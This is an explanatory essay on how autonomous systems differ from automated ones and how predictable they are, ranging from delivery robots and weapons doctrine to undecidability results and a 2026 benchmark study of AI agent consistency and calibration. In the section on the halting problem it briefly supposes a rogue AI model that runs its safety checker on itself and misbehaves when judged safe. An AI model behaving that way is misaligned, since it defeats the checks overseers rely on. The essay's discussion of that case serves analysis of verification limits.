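# Predictability of autonomous systems and the trade-off between machine autonomy and human control

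## What makes a system autonomous rather than automated?

An autonomous system receives a goal and chooses its own course of action, without a person specifying or approving each step. An automated system follows a fixed set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules and the inputs can predict the output. People usually class driverless taxis and spacecraft that plan their own observations as autonomous, and washing machines and lifts as automated. The difference affects how well people can predict what a machine will do, and therefore how well they can check it before use, explain its accidents and keep control of it. However, engineers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about where the boundary lies, and some of them doubt that it exists.

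A suitcase-sized robot that carries parcels along pavements could be automated or autonomous. In the automated version, an engineer has programmed the route: 200 metres north, wait at the crossing for the green signal, turn left, stop at number 14. If something blocks the way, the robot halts until the obstacle is gone. Anyone with the program and a record of the sensor readings can work out what the robot did at every moment. The autonomous version receives only the address. It has a map, cameras and software that compares possible routes, picks one and revises it on the way. If roadworks close the pavement, this robot may cross the street, go back round the block or wait, without anyone at the depot telling it which to do.

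Both robots have the same goal, which is to deliver a parcel to a doorstep. They also have the same available actions (roll forward, turn, stop, cross) and the same environment, meaning everything outside the robot that affects whether those actions work, such as kerbs, rain, dogs and people. On an empty street, a bystander could not tell the two apart. Both journeys involve choices, but the engineer made the programmed robot's choices in advance, while the other robot's software makes them during the trip, in circumstances the engineer may never have thought about.

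### Competing definitions

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication that the ministry has since archived, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. On this account, an automated system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, and its output is predictable to anyone who knows the rules. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. The ministry adds that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

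The word "understands" is hard to apply here. If an address and a method for ranking routes are enough for the robot to understand the depot's intent, then a satnav partly qualifies. If they are not enough, it's hard to name a machine that does qualify, and the ministry accordingly held that fully autonomous weapon systems did not exist and might not for many years. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) found the same split among governments negotiating at the United Nations. Some defined autonomy so broadly that it covered weapons already in service, and others so narrowly that it covered only future ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats such weapons as already in use, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Its disagreement with the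 ministry comes mostly from different definitions, not from nine years of technical progress. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume of 2015, Paul Scharre had already counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons able to engage incoming attacks by themselves under human supervision.

Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, avoids the problem of understanding by ignoring what goes on inside the machine. A control engineer, Antsaklis calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can reach those goals by itself without outside intervention. Uncertainty is essential to the definition. With perfect knowledge of the machine and its surroundings, an engineer could program every movement ahead of time, and the robot with the fixed route would do as well as the other one. Antsaklis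 compares an airport train with a car in a city. The train runs on rails that passengers can't reach, and the main thing that varies is how many people get on and off. The car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and drivers who change lanes without warning. He then proposes a measure:

$$L = \text{(measure of the set of goals)} \times \text{(measure of the set of uncertainties)}$$

where *L* is the level of autonomy. For the same goal, a robot that copes with rain and roadworks has a higher *L* than one that copes only with rain. Because the two terms multiply, a machine that faces no uncertainty has no autonomy at all, however impressive its goal. The price of this tidiness is that a car's cruise control, which holds a speed against hills and wind, comes out as slightly autonomous. And comparing unlike machines requires someone to put a dog and a rainstorm on a common scale, which the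 formula alone doesn't do.

The *Body of Knowledge definitions*, from safety researchers at the University of York, describe autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. All software makes decisions in the trivial sense of choosing between branches of a program, so the York group narrows the term to decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that require some understanding of the situation, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp-post. A kettle that switches itself off is therefore automatic but not autonomous. The group also requires that the machine have the authority to decide, which suggests that someone has delegated that authority to it.

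What a machine can do by itself may differ from what it is allowed to do. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) uses "self-sufficiency" for a machine's ability to take care of itself and "self-directedness" for its freedom from outside control. Its example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. The paper calls this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, would be letting a delivery robot roam a shopping centre when its cameras can't detect glass doors.

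For questions about predictability, it is most useful to define autonomy as the doctrine does, by the machine's ability to choose among alternatives, but without requiring that the machine understand. This matches the opening definition, in which a person supplies the goal and the machine settles the steps. The uncertainty that Antsaklis emphasizes explains why anyone would build such a machine, and the York group's reference to authority reflects the fact that people decide whether to let it run.

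### Autonomy belongs to functions

The same machine can be autonomous in one respect and not in another. In Williams and Scharre, Scharre gives the example of a driverless car, which drives itself to a destination that a person picks. The delivery robot may plan its route autonomously, return to its charger by a fixed rule whenever its battery falls below 20%, and have no control over which parcels it carries. Calling the whole robot autonomous, or semi-autonomous, obscures these differences.

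Labelling a whole system automated or autonomous also hides what is at stake. Scharre points out that a toaster and a landmine both work by simple switches, without human involvement once set, but nobody would regulate them alike. Boulanin prefers to speak of functions for this reason, since autonomous navigation in a weapon worries lawyers much less than autonomous targeting.

Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Andrew Williams, Scharre's co-editor, notes that an unmanned aircraft has nobody aboard, but the system that keeps it flying includes a ground crew. Similarly, the robot on the pavement may look fully autonomous by itself, but not if the system includes the depot staff who load it and choose its destinations. Williams would replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions", which is more accurate but probably too clumsy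 to catch on. The shorter term does little harm if the task is stated. A system is therefore *fully autonomous* only for a stated task, when it acts without a person approving its choices or standing by to take over.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried for decades to rank machines by how much they do without human control. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels, and later writers usually reprint it in condensed form. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then fewer options, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the requirement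 to report afterwards weakens with each level. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Military and legal writing more commonly uses a coarser scheme with three positions. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a busy road. With a human *in the loop*, it requests permission from the depot and doesn't move until someone approves. With a human *on the loop*, it starts crossing while someone watches the video and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, it crosses without anyone approving or watching.

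The standard scale for cars comes from SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, and has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, as long as the car stays within its *operational design domain*, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks its makers designed it for. For the delivery robot, the domain might be pavements in one town, in daylight, with no snow. A level 5 car would have no such limits and could go wherever a competent driver could.

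These ladders are useful shorthand, but they leave out a good deal. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department stop arguing about levels altogether. In the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues reprint, the board objects that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time. Each function divides labour between person and computer in its own way, and that division can change from minute to minute. Developers had turned a description of how people and computers share work into a roadmap. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the order of the levels isn't always clear, since a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at once.

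Autonomy level numbers don't support much arithmetic either. Williams explains in a chapter of Williams and Scharre that level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. One remedy is to score several functions separately, as a NASA team did when it rated each of four stages (observing, interpreting, deciding, acting) on its own eight-level scale. This describes a system more accurately, but it allows 8⁴ = 4,096 different profiles, which can't be reduced to a single number without losing information.

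The ladders rank the person's role and leave out the range of things the machine might do, which is a worse gap when the concern is predictability. A kettle that switches itself off without asking or telling anyone belongs near the top of the ten-level scale, yet it is about as predictable as a machine can be. The SAE levels have a similar problem, since a shuttle that circles one campus and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4.

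### Whether the distinction is artificial

Autonomy comes in so many degrees and dimensions that its contrast with automation may be only verbal. Tim McFarland, a scholar of the law of war, argued in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) that the line between the two is artificial. He uses "decides" to mean that a computer starts an action because its program instructs it to, rather than because an operator has just given a command. On this view, the robot given only an address follows rules, as the other robot does. Its rules cover how to compare routes, and people either wrote them or set up the process that produced them. McFarland's *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?* (2020) describes autonomous weapons without relying on a sharp line, as systems that do some of the work of selecting and attacking targets so that people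 need not perform every step.

McFarland has a strong case. Scharre concedes that there are no clear boundaries between automatic, automated and autonomous machines, and his examples of what people often call "automated" include both self-driving cars and programmable thermostats. Williams tries to preserve the distinction by proposing that autonomous systems, unlike automatic ones, won't always give the same output for the same input, but this test doesn't work very well. A route planner with no random element gives the same route every time if the inputs are identical, and a fruit machine gives different results on every pull though nobody thinks it autonomous. Williams himself considers the distinction almost irrelevant to deciding how much control people should have.

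The difference is therefore probably one of degree, though it can be large. The University of York group offers a reasonable account of these degrees, in which "autonomous" is the better word where the environment is open, the options are very numerous or even unbounded, and there is considerable uncertainty about the situation or what to do. If the programmed robot meets five crossings and can only go or wait at each, there are 2⁵ = 32 cases, which an engineer can go through in an afternoon. If the other robot passes ten junctions with three ways out of each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of turns, even without counting pedestrians. Both robots follow rules, but a person can work out beforehand everything those rules will lead to only for the first robot.

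The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* gives a practical reason to distinguish "autonomous" from "automated". It separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how the system will perform in a particular circumstance. Reliability is a concern with any complex machine, while predictability is a particular problem with autonomous ones. A depot may know that its robots fail on one trip in a thousand without knowing what one of them will do when it reaches roadworks. Borderline machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, will continue to be called both automated and autonomous, and the choice of label matters little.

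### Checking the robot, helping it, and agents without wheels

Before the depot lets its robot out, it needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do, such as keep below 6 km/h, stop when someone steps in front of it, and leave the parcel at the right address. *Verification* checks whether the robot meets the specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification itself is right. If the robot leaves a parcel at the right address but in the middle of a wheelchair ramp, it has met the specification, and the fault lies in the specification. The engineers can specify every movement of the robot with the fixed route. For the other robot, they can specify goals and limits but not the movements, because its software hasn't chosen them yet.

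Autonomous vehicles can receive *remote assistance*, which is information or advice from a distant person, while they keep driving themselves. Suppose the robot stops at a garden hose across the pavement and sends a picture to the depot, where someone replies that it is safe to roll over. If that person instead steered the robot over the hose with a joystick, that would be remote driving, and the robot's steering would not be autonomous for those few seconds.

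An autonomous system does not need a body. When a delivery fails, the depot might hand the problem to an *AI agent*, a program that uses an AI model and software tools to pursue a task over many steps. If the depot tells it only to sort out the missed delivery, the agent might read the customer's emails, look up the robot's timetable, book a new slot and issue a refund. Its environment consists of messages, databases and websites. The depot may learn which steps the agent took only by reading the log.

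## In what sense is an autonomous system only partly predictable?

An autonomous system is *partially predictable* when people can foresee its overall result but not the individual actions that lead to it. The UK Ministry of Defence describes autonomous aircraft this way. The description seems contradictory at first, because an aircraft's overall activity consists of its individual actions.

An observer can confidently predict where the delivery robot will end up without being able to predict its path. Suppose there are 20 obstacles on the pavement (bins, lamp-posts, parked bicycles) and the robot can pass each one on the left or the right. If the choices are independent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible paths, all ending at the same door. Someone who has no idea which side the robot favours has less than a one-in-a-million chance of predicting the whole path. Even an observer who knows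 the robot's habits well enough to guess each choice correctly nine times out of ten will get all 20 right only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time.

The robot's arrival at the doorstep is predictable because the robot corrects for whatever happens on the way. A thermostat works similarly. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict tonight's room temperature but not when the boiler will fire, because that depends on the weather and on who leaves the door open. The temperature prediction fails if the system can't correct enough, for instance if the boiler is too small for a very cold night. The doctrine's claim that the overall activity will be predictable is therefore slightly too strong. If each of the 20 obstacles had a 1% chance of trapping the robot, it would complete only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of its trips.

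Predicting the result also leaves out much that people care about, including what the system does to achieve it. For example, a delivery robot may bring a parcel on time but run over somebody's foot on the way. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that there are endless paths to any desirable end, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects.

### Why a chess engine's victory is easier to foresee than its moves

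Chess gives a clearer example because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, compares two players. Deep Blue is the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and RandomBlue is an imaginary program. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer who can't tell which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same probabilities.

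The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but Deep Blue will probably win the game and RandomBlue will probably lose to any decent player. An unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, which should worry its opponent, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer therefore predicts the result from knowing how each program selects its moves, and could not have done so by adding up forecasts of single moves.

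Chess ratings show how strong such a forecast can be. In the Elo system, a player who is rated *d* points above an opponent can expect this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

We can use ratings to estimate how well a chess engine will score against an opponent without predicting any of its moves. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64%. *Depth of satisficing* (2015), a blog post on computer chess, put the rating of Magnus Carlsen, then the champion, at 2850 and those of the best engines above 3200. A lead of 350 points gives an engine an expected score of about 88% against Carlsen. Against someone rated 2200, the usual threshold for a master, its expected score is 99.7%.

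### Who is predicting what

Whether a system is predictable depends on what someone wants to know about it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field for forecasting AI performance and safety, gives the example of a driverless car about to set off for the mountains in rain and fog, free to choose its own route and driving style. The passengers want to know whether they will arrive safely. A pedestrian at a crossing would want to know whether the car will stop in the next two seconds, and the company that runs it might want to know how many of next month's trips will end in a complaint. These forecasts differ in subject, precision and how far ahead they look, and a good forecast for one question may not help answer the others.

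The paper also describes six hypothetical driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. Predicting the failures of C and D requires knowing about both bends and fog. E and F fail in patterns that no simple formula using bends and fog can capture. System A is more useful than E, despite having the same average, because its owner can keep it off winding roads.

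To measure the difference, the paper defines unpredictability as the error that remains after the best available forecaster has done its work. With squared error as the score, a simple version is:

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F} \; \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - v)^2\right]$$

Here *v* is 1 if the trip succeeds and 0 if it fails, $\hat{p}$ is the forecast probability of success, and *F* is the set of forecasting methods available to the forecaster. A forecaster who knows only the 62.5% average has an expected error of 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.23. A forecaster who knows exactly which roads the car will fail on has an error of 0. The error depends on *F* because an engineer with a simulator and a year of records can predict things that a pedestrian can't. Predictability isn't desirable by itself, since a car that crashes on every trip also has an error of 0.

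### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two senses of predictability. *Technical predictability* is how consistently a system performs under known conditions. *Operational predictability* is how well people can anticipate its actions in the place and circumstances of its use.

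A delivery robot that stops for a dummy pedestrian in 998 of 1,000 test-yard trials, always at about the same distance, has high technical predictability. But if the depot then sends it to an unfamiliar town on market day, staff may have little idea which streets it will take or how often it will stop, even if nothing malfunctions. Better brakes won't help them predict this, but a fixed rule can. The Ministry of Defence notes that most unmanned aircraft have a procedure for losing their radio link, such as circling, climbing or flying back to base, so operators who lose contact at least know what the aircraft will try to do.

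Engineers can measure a system's technical predictability in a test yard, but its operational predictability is harder to specify because it depends partly on who is predicting. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it varies with the surroundings and with people's capacity to understand the system. The same robot may be more predictable to a technician who has followed it for six months than to a new recruit.

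Predicting a system is also different from understanding it. Holland Michel treats them as separate requirements, saying that an AI system should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand. A baker can predict that dough will rise without knowing anything about yeast, while a physicist who understands dice can't predict the next throw. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver its parcel. Its engineers may be able to explain afterwards that low sun blinded the camera, but the paper considers it more important whether they could have predicted the failure before the robot left.

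### Where the unpredictability comes from

Much of an autonomous system's unpredictability comes from its environment. A pavement is an open environment, meaning that nobody can list in advance everything that might turn up on it, such as an inflatable arch at a street party. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will therefore suffer failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. More data helps only up to a point. A year of data from quiet mornings, for example, is little help in predicting what will happen at a street party. Reid argues in *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a talk from Australia's defence science agency, that longer records give more information only if the process producing the data stays the same, which it rarely does in war.

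Learned behaviour is harder to foresee than programmed behaviour because no engineer wrote the rules. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit the training examples. An engineer can inspect every number and still not know how a robot will respond to something unusual, such as a child in a costume. Unexpected behaviour is sometimes useful. Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, recalls that the Go program AlphaGo won the second game of its match against Lee Sedol partly through a move that no human player would have made.

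Some programs also use chance. AI agents built on language models commonly pick each next word by drawing from a list of probabilities, so the same request can lead to different steps on different runs. If the chance is genuine, there is a minimum expected error that no forecaster can beat, even with more computing power. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. In practice, much of a program's "chance" comes from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. An engineer who saves the seed and reproduces everything else can repeat the run, but this doesn't help a customer who can't see the seed.

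Interaction can make even simple machines hard to predict. Suppose two shops sell the same £30 book, and each has a program that sets its price once a day. One program charges 1% less than the rival, and the other charges 27% more. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.27 ≈ 1.26 each day, so after 20 days the book costs about £2,900. Someone who knew both rules could easily have predicted this, but each owner knew only one. Spazian and colleagues warn of similar hidden interactions and feedback loops between autonomous weapons, for instance within a swarm. Reid adds that interacting controllers can produce the uncertainty that people install them to manage.

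The system can also change after people have learned to predict it. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, observes that every software fix and new feature can alter behaviour in ways that only more testing will reveal. An update that makes the robot avoid puddles might send it into the cycle lane on wet days. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to predict because it can change without an update. Wallach considers it impossible to retest such a system continually.

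### Why a deterministic system can still be unpredictable

A system is *deterministic* if the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. Reid argues that such a system can still be unpredictable, and that a system can be predictable without being deterministic.

The forecaster may lack information. Suppose the delivery robot's planner estimates 412.0 seconds for one route and 412.1 for another, and always chooses the faster one. If a van briefly blocks the pavement on the first route, the second becomes faster, and the robot goes down a different street, where it meets different people and makes a different series of choices. The planner has followed its rule exactly, but nobody at the depot could have used that rule to predict the change without knowing about the van.

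Some rules also magnify small errors. One well-known rule replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*), then repeats. The rule involves no chance, but a small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. Because 2³⁰ is about a billion, someone who knows the starting number to nine decimal places will have no useful forecast after about 30 steps. By contrast, nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but the number of heads in a million tosses will fall between 499,000 and 501,000 about 95% of the time.

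Limited computing power can also make a system only partly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a forecaster who could use any computable method could perfectly predict a deterministic system, but that finding the right method is generally intractable.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

These difficulties are all practical, and better sensors or longer testing might reduce them. Several writers make the stronger claim that predicting or verifying AI is impossible in principle.

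The oldest argument of this kind concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checker always gets this right. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to safety. In its example, a hypothetical rogue model runs a copy of the safety checker on itself and misbehaves if the checker classifies it as safe.

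Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this. It states that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies only to behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a property of the program's structure, such as having at most 100 internal states, can be checked.

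The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, including those written to defeat it, but it leaves open a proof about one program that engineers built to be checked. Suppose the last step in the delivery robot's software compares the planner's speed command with 6 km/h and sends the motors the lower value. Anyone who reads that step can prove that the motors never receive a command above 6 km/h on any of the million paths, without knowing which path the robot will take. The proof covers only the commands, so the robot could still go faster on an icy hill. A general checker may also answer "don't know" for hard cases and still be right whenever it gives a definite answer.

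Melo and colleagues make this point themselves, stressing the word "arbitrary". Engineers can build an unlimited number of provably safe systems by combining components already proved safe in ways that preserve safety. Many neural networks also perform a fixed number of calculations and then stop, so in principle someone could test them on every possible input, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of only 100 pixels. When a developer runs such a network in a loop to make an agent, the agent may no longer be guaranteed to stop, but limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee.

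Gumbau Mezquita replies that this isn't enough for a general AI that rewrites its own code. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though in the worst case the calculation would be impractically long. But he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This result again concerns all systems at once, so an owner can still freeze the software or allow only changes that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, and they probably would slow a self-improving system down, but a delivery robot probably doesn't need to rewrite its own code.

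### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that some programs are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. His best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. Some of these rules fit on one line, yet nobody has found a formula for the patterns they produce.

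Irreducibility limits prediction less than it may seem to. A forecaster can predict what a program will do by running it, given a copy, a fast enough computer and the right inputs. For a robot on a pavement, the inputs are usually the main obstacle, because nobody knows in advance what pedestrians will do. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible systems become predictable on a larger scale when one ignores their small-scale details. The doctrine makes a similar claim about aircraft, but a result about some cellular automata can't guarantee that it holds for any particular machine.

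### Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Yampolskiy argues that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The argument is persuasive for a person playing chess without tools, because a novice who could foresee each of Deep Blue's moves could play them and win. It is weaker as a general proof, because people can use tools to predict. Someone with a copy of a deterministic chess engine can predict its moves by running the copy and still be a poor chess player. The argument also doesn't rule out predicting some of a system's decisions. For example, a beginner can name the next move when a player in check has only one legal move. Arbital makes a further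 exception for simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy quotes a suggestion that even a program less capable than a person may be hard to predict if it searches among options that people don't normally consider. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance and that people can often predict overall outcomes.

His conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible goes further than his argument supports. It assumes that people who can't foresee an action can't know whether it will be safe. A programmer who can't predict any of a chess engine's moves can still prove that it will never make an illegal one. Specifying which actions an autonomous machine must never take is much harder, but the machine's superior intelligence alone doesn't make it impossible.

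### Trust without prediction

People rely on many things they can't fully predict, including each other. Danks, a philosopher, distinguishes two grounds for trust. The first is predictability, as when people trust a computer because they know what it will do, even if they have no idea why. The second is knowing someone's reasons, which lets people trust a spouse or a surgeon even when they can't predict the exact decision. He argues that predictability alone may support strong trust only in automated machines, because developers build autonomous ones partly so that they can do something unexpected.

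This standard seems too strict where only the result matters. A shop that has sent 10,000 parcels by robot can reasonably trust the next one to arrive, whichever side of the lamp-posts the robot passes. But passengers in a driverless car care about more than arriving, and knowing the system's reasons would be valuable to them.

People usually infer someone's reasons by assuming that person thinks roughly as they do, which can mislead them about an autonomous system. Danks gives the example of a ball that rolls into the road. Most human drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. A passenger who sees an autonomous car steer towards a clear lane may assume it has also accounted for a possible child, when its software has detected only an obstacle to avoid. If the car swerves without slowing, it may hit the child. Watching the car on ordinary days wouldn't have corrected the passenger's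 mistake, because on an empty road a car that allows for a child can look the same as one that only avoids the ball.

Danks considers building cars that reason more like people, so that passengers would interpret the cars correctly. He expects this to require a massive change in research, because much of the progress in machine learning came from no longer requiring machines to work in human-like ways. Telling passengers how the car actually responds to a ball would be easier, but if the car learned that behaviour from examples, its engineers may not know how it responds either.

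## How predictable are current AI agents when they are measured?

An AI agent's average success rate is easy to measure, and for the leading models it has risen quickly. Whether an agent will succeed on its next run, and which steps it will take, are harder to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but reliability, which the Princeton team scores by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little.

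The team used two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The 165 questions from GAIA require an agent to search the web, read files or run code, and people typically get more than 90% of such questions right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes flights or issues refunds under written rules. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

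Each agent attempted each task five times with identical instructions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real customers, and changed the format of the data. In another set of runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

### Two agents with the same average

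Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of their runs. The first has an independent 90% chance of success on every run, so it will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so it has a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a task picked at random. Its owner can also find out which task it fails and give that task to a person. This wouldn't help with the first agent, which is equally likely to fail on any task.

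Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these cases with a measure called outcome consistency. For one task it is

$$C = (2p - 1)^2$$

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1. Four score 0.6² = 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure rewards an agent for being the same every time and ignores whether it is any good. Five runs give only a rough estimate, and a flattering one. An agent with an even chance on every run deserves a score of 0 but would average 0.2, since luck alone sometimes produces four or five matching results.

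Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported a similar result in "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" (*Nature*, 2024).

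Agents become more consistent on tasks they have nearly mastered. With a 99% chance of success on each run, an agent succeeds eight times in a row 92% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

### The same actions in a different order

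Two successful runs can still differ in their steps. The researchers compared the mix of actions in each pair of runs and, separately, the order. Suppose an agent handles a refund by looking up the booking, checking the policy, issuing the refund and writing to the customer, but on the next run checks the policy before looking up the booking. The mix of actions is identical, so that score is 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

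The agents scored substantially higher on the mix than on the order, so someone who has watched a few runs can list the tools an agent will probably use but will have more trouble predicting their order. Often the order doesn't matter, as with the refund above, though it would if the agent sometimes issued the refund before checking the policy. Even when the order doesn't affect the result, the variation makes more work for an auditor who expects a fixed procedure.

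The amount of work agents did also varied between repeated runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, where agents depend on whatever they find on the web. This variation makes costs hard to budget. The researchers give the example of a data-analysis agent that makes 3 tool calls on one run and 47 on another for the same request.

Variation is sometimes useful. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be much use, and an agent that can try several routes may get round an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the scores for steps out of the total in such cases.

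### Faults and rewordings

Most of the agents scored close to the maximum when faced with timeouts, error messages and reformatted data. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more. The score for rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA.

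The researchers' explanation is that an airline desk offers only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request will usually still take the same action. When an agent searches the open web, a slight misreading can start it on a different line of search that leads further from the answer with every step. If this is right, a company that tests its agent on a tightly structured task will probably overestimate how predictable the agent will be on a looser one.

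### Confidence that is right on average

An unpredictable agent would be easier to manage if it warned users before it failed. *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well an agent separates successes from failures by giving higher confidence to the tasks that succeed.

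An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence separating successes from failures, or the reverse. An agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks and states 70% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show its owner which 30 tasks to check. Another agent might state 60% on each of its 70 successes and 40% on each of its 30 failures. Its calibration is poor, since tasks marked 60% always succeed and tasks marked 40% always fail, but its owner can catch every failure by checking all tasks marked below 50%.

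Calibration, or how accurately agents estimate how often they fail, has improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models generally did best. Discrimination, or how well agents identify which runs fail, improved from a very low level on τ-bench but did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Keeping only the runs in which an agent was most confident hardly raised accuracy on τ-bench for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain.

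Mistakes in the test can also make an agent look overconfident. Agents were worse calibrated on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 checked tasks, because a confident agent that solved a task was marked as failing whenever the answer key was wrong.

The scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show that an agent's stated confidence can be little better than its average success rate at predicting whether it will succeed. Princeton HAL's *Agent*, the study's dashboard page for that model, lists an accuracy of 62.8% on one benchmark and 79.5% on the other. The predictability score, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the stated confidence, is 0.80 on the first and 0.84 on the second. Predicting the average success rate for every task would score 1 − 0.628 × 0.372 ≈ 0.77 on the first benchmark and 1 − 0.795 × 0.205 ≈ 0.84 on the second. Assuming that the accuracy and predictability figures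 cover the same runs, GPT-5.5's stated confidence was slightly better than this baseline on the first benchmark and about equal to it on the second.

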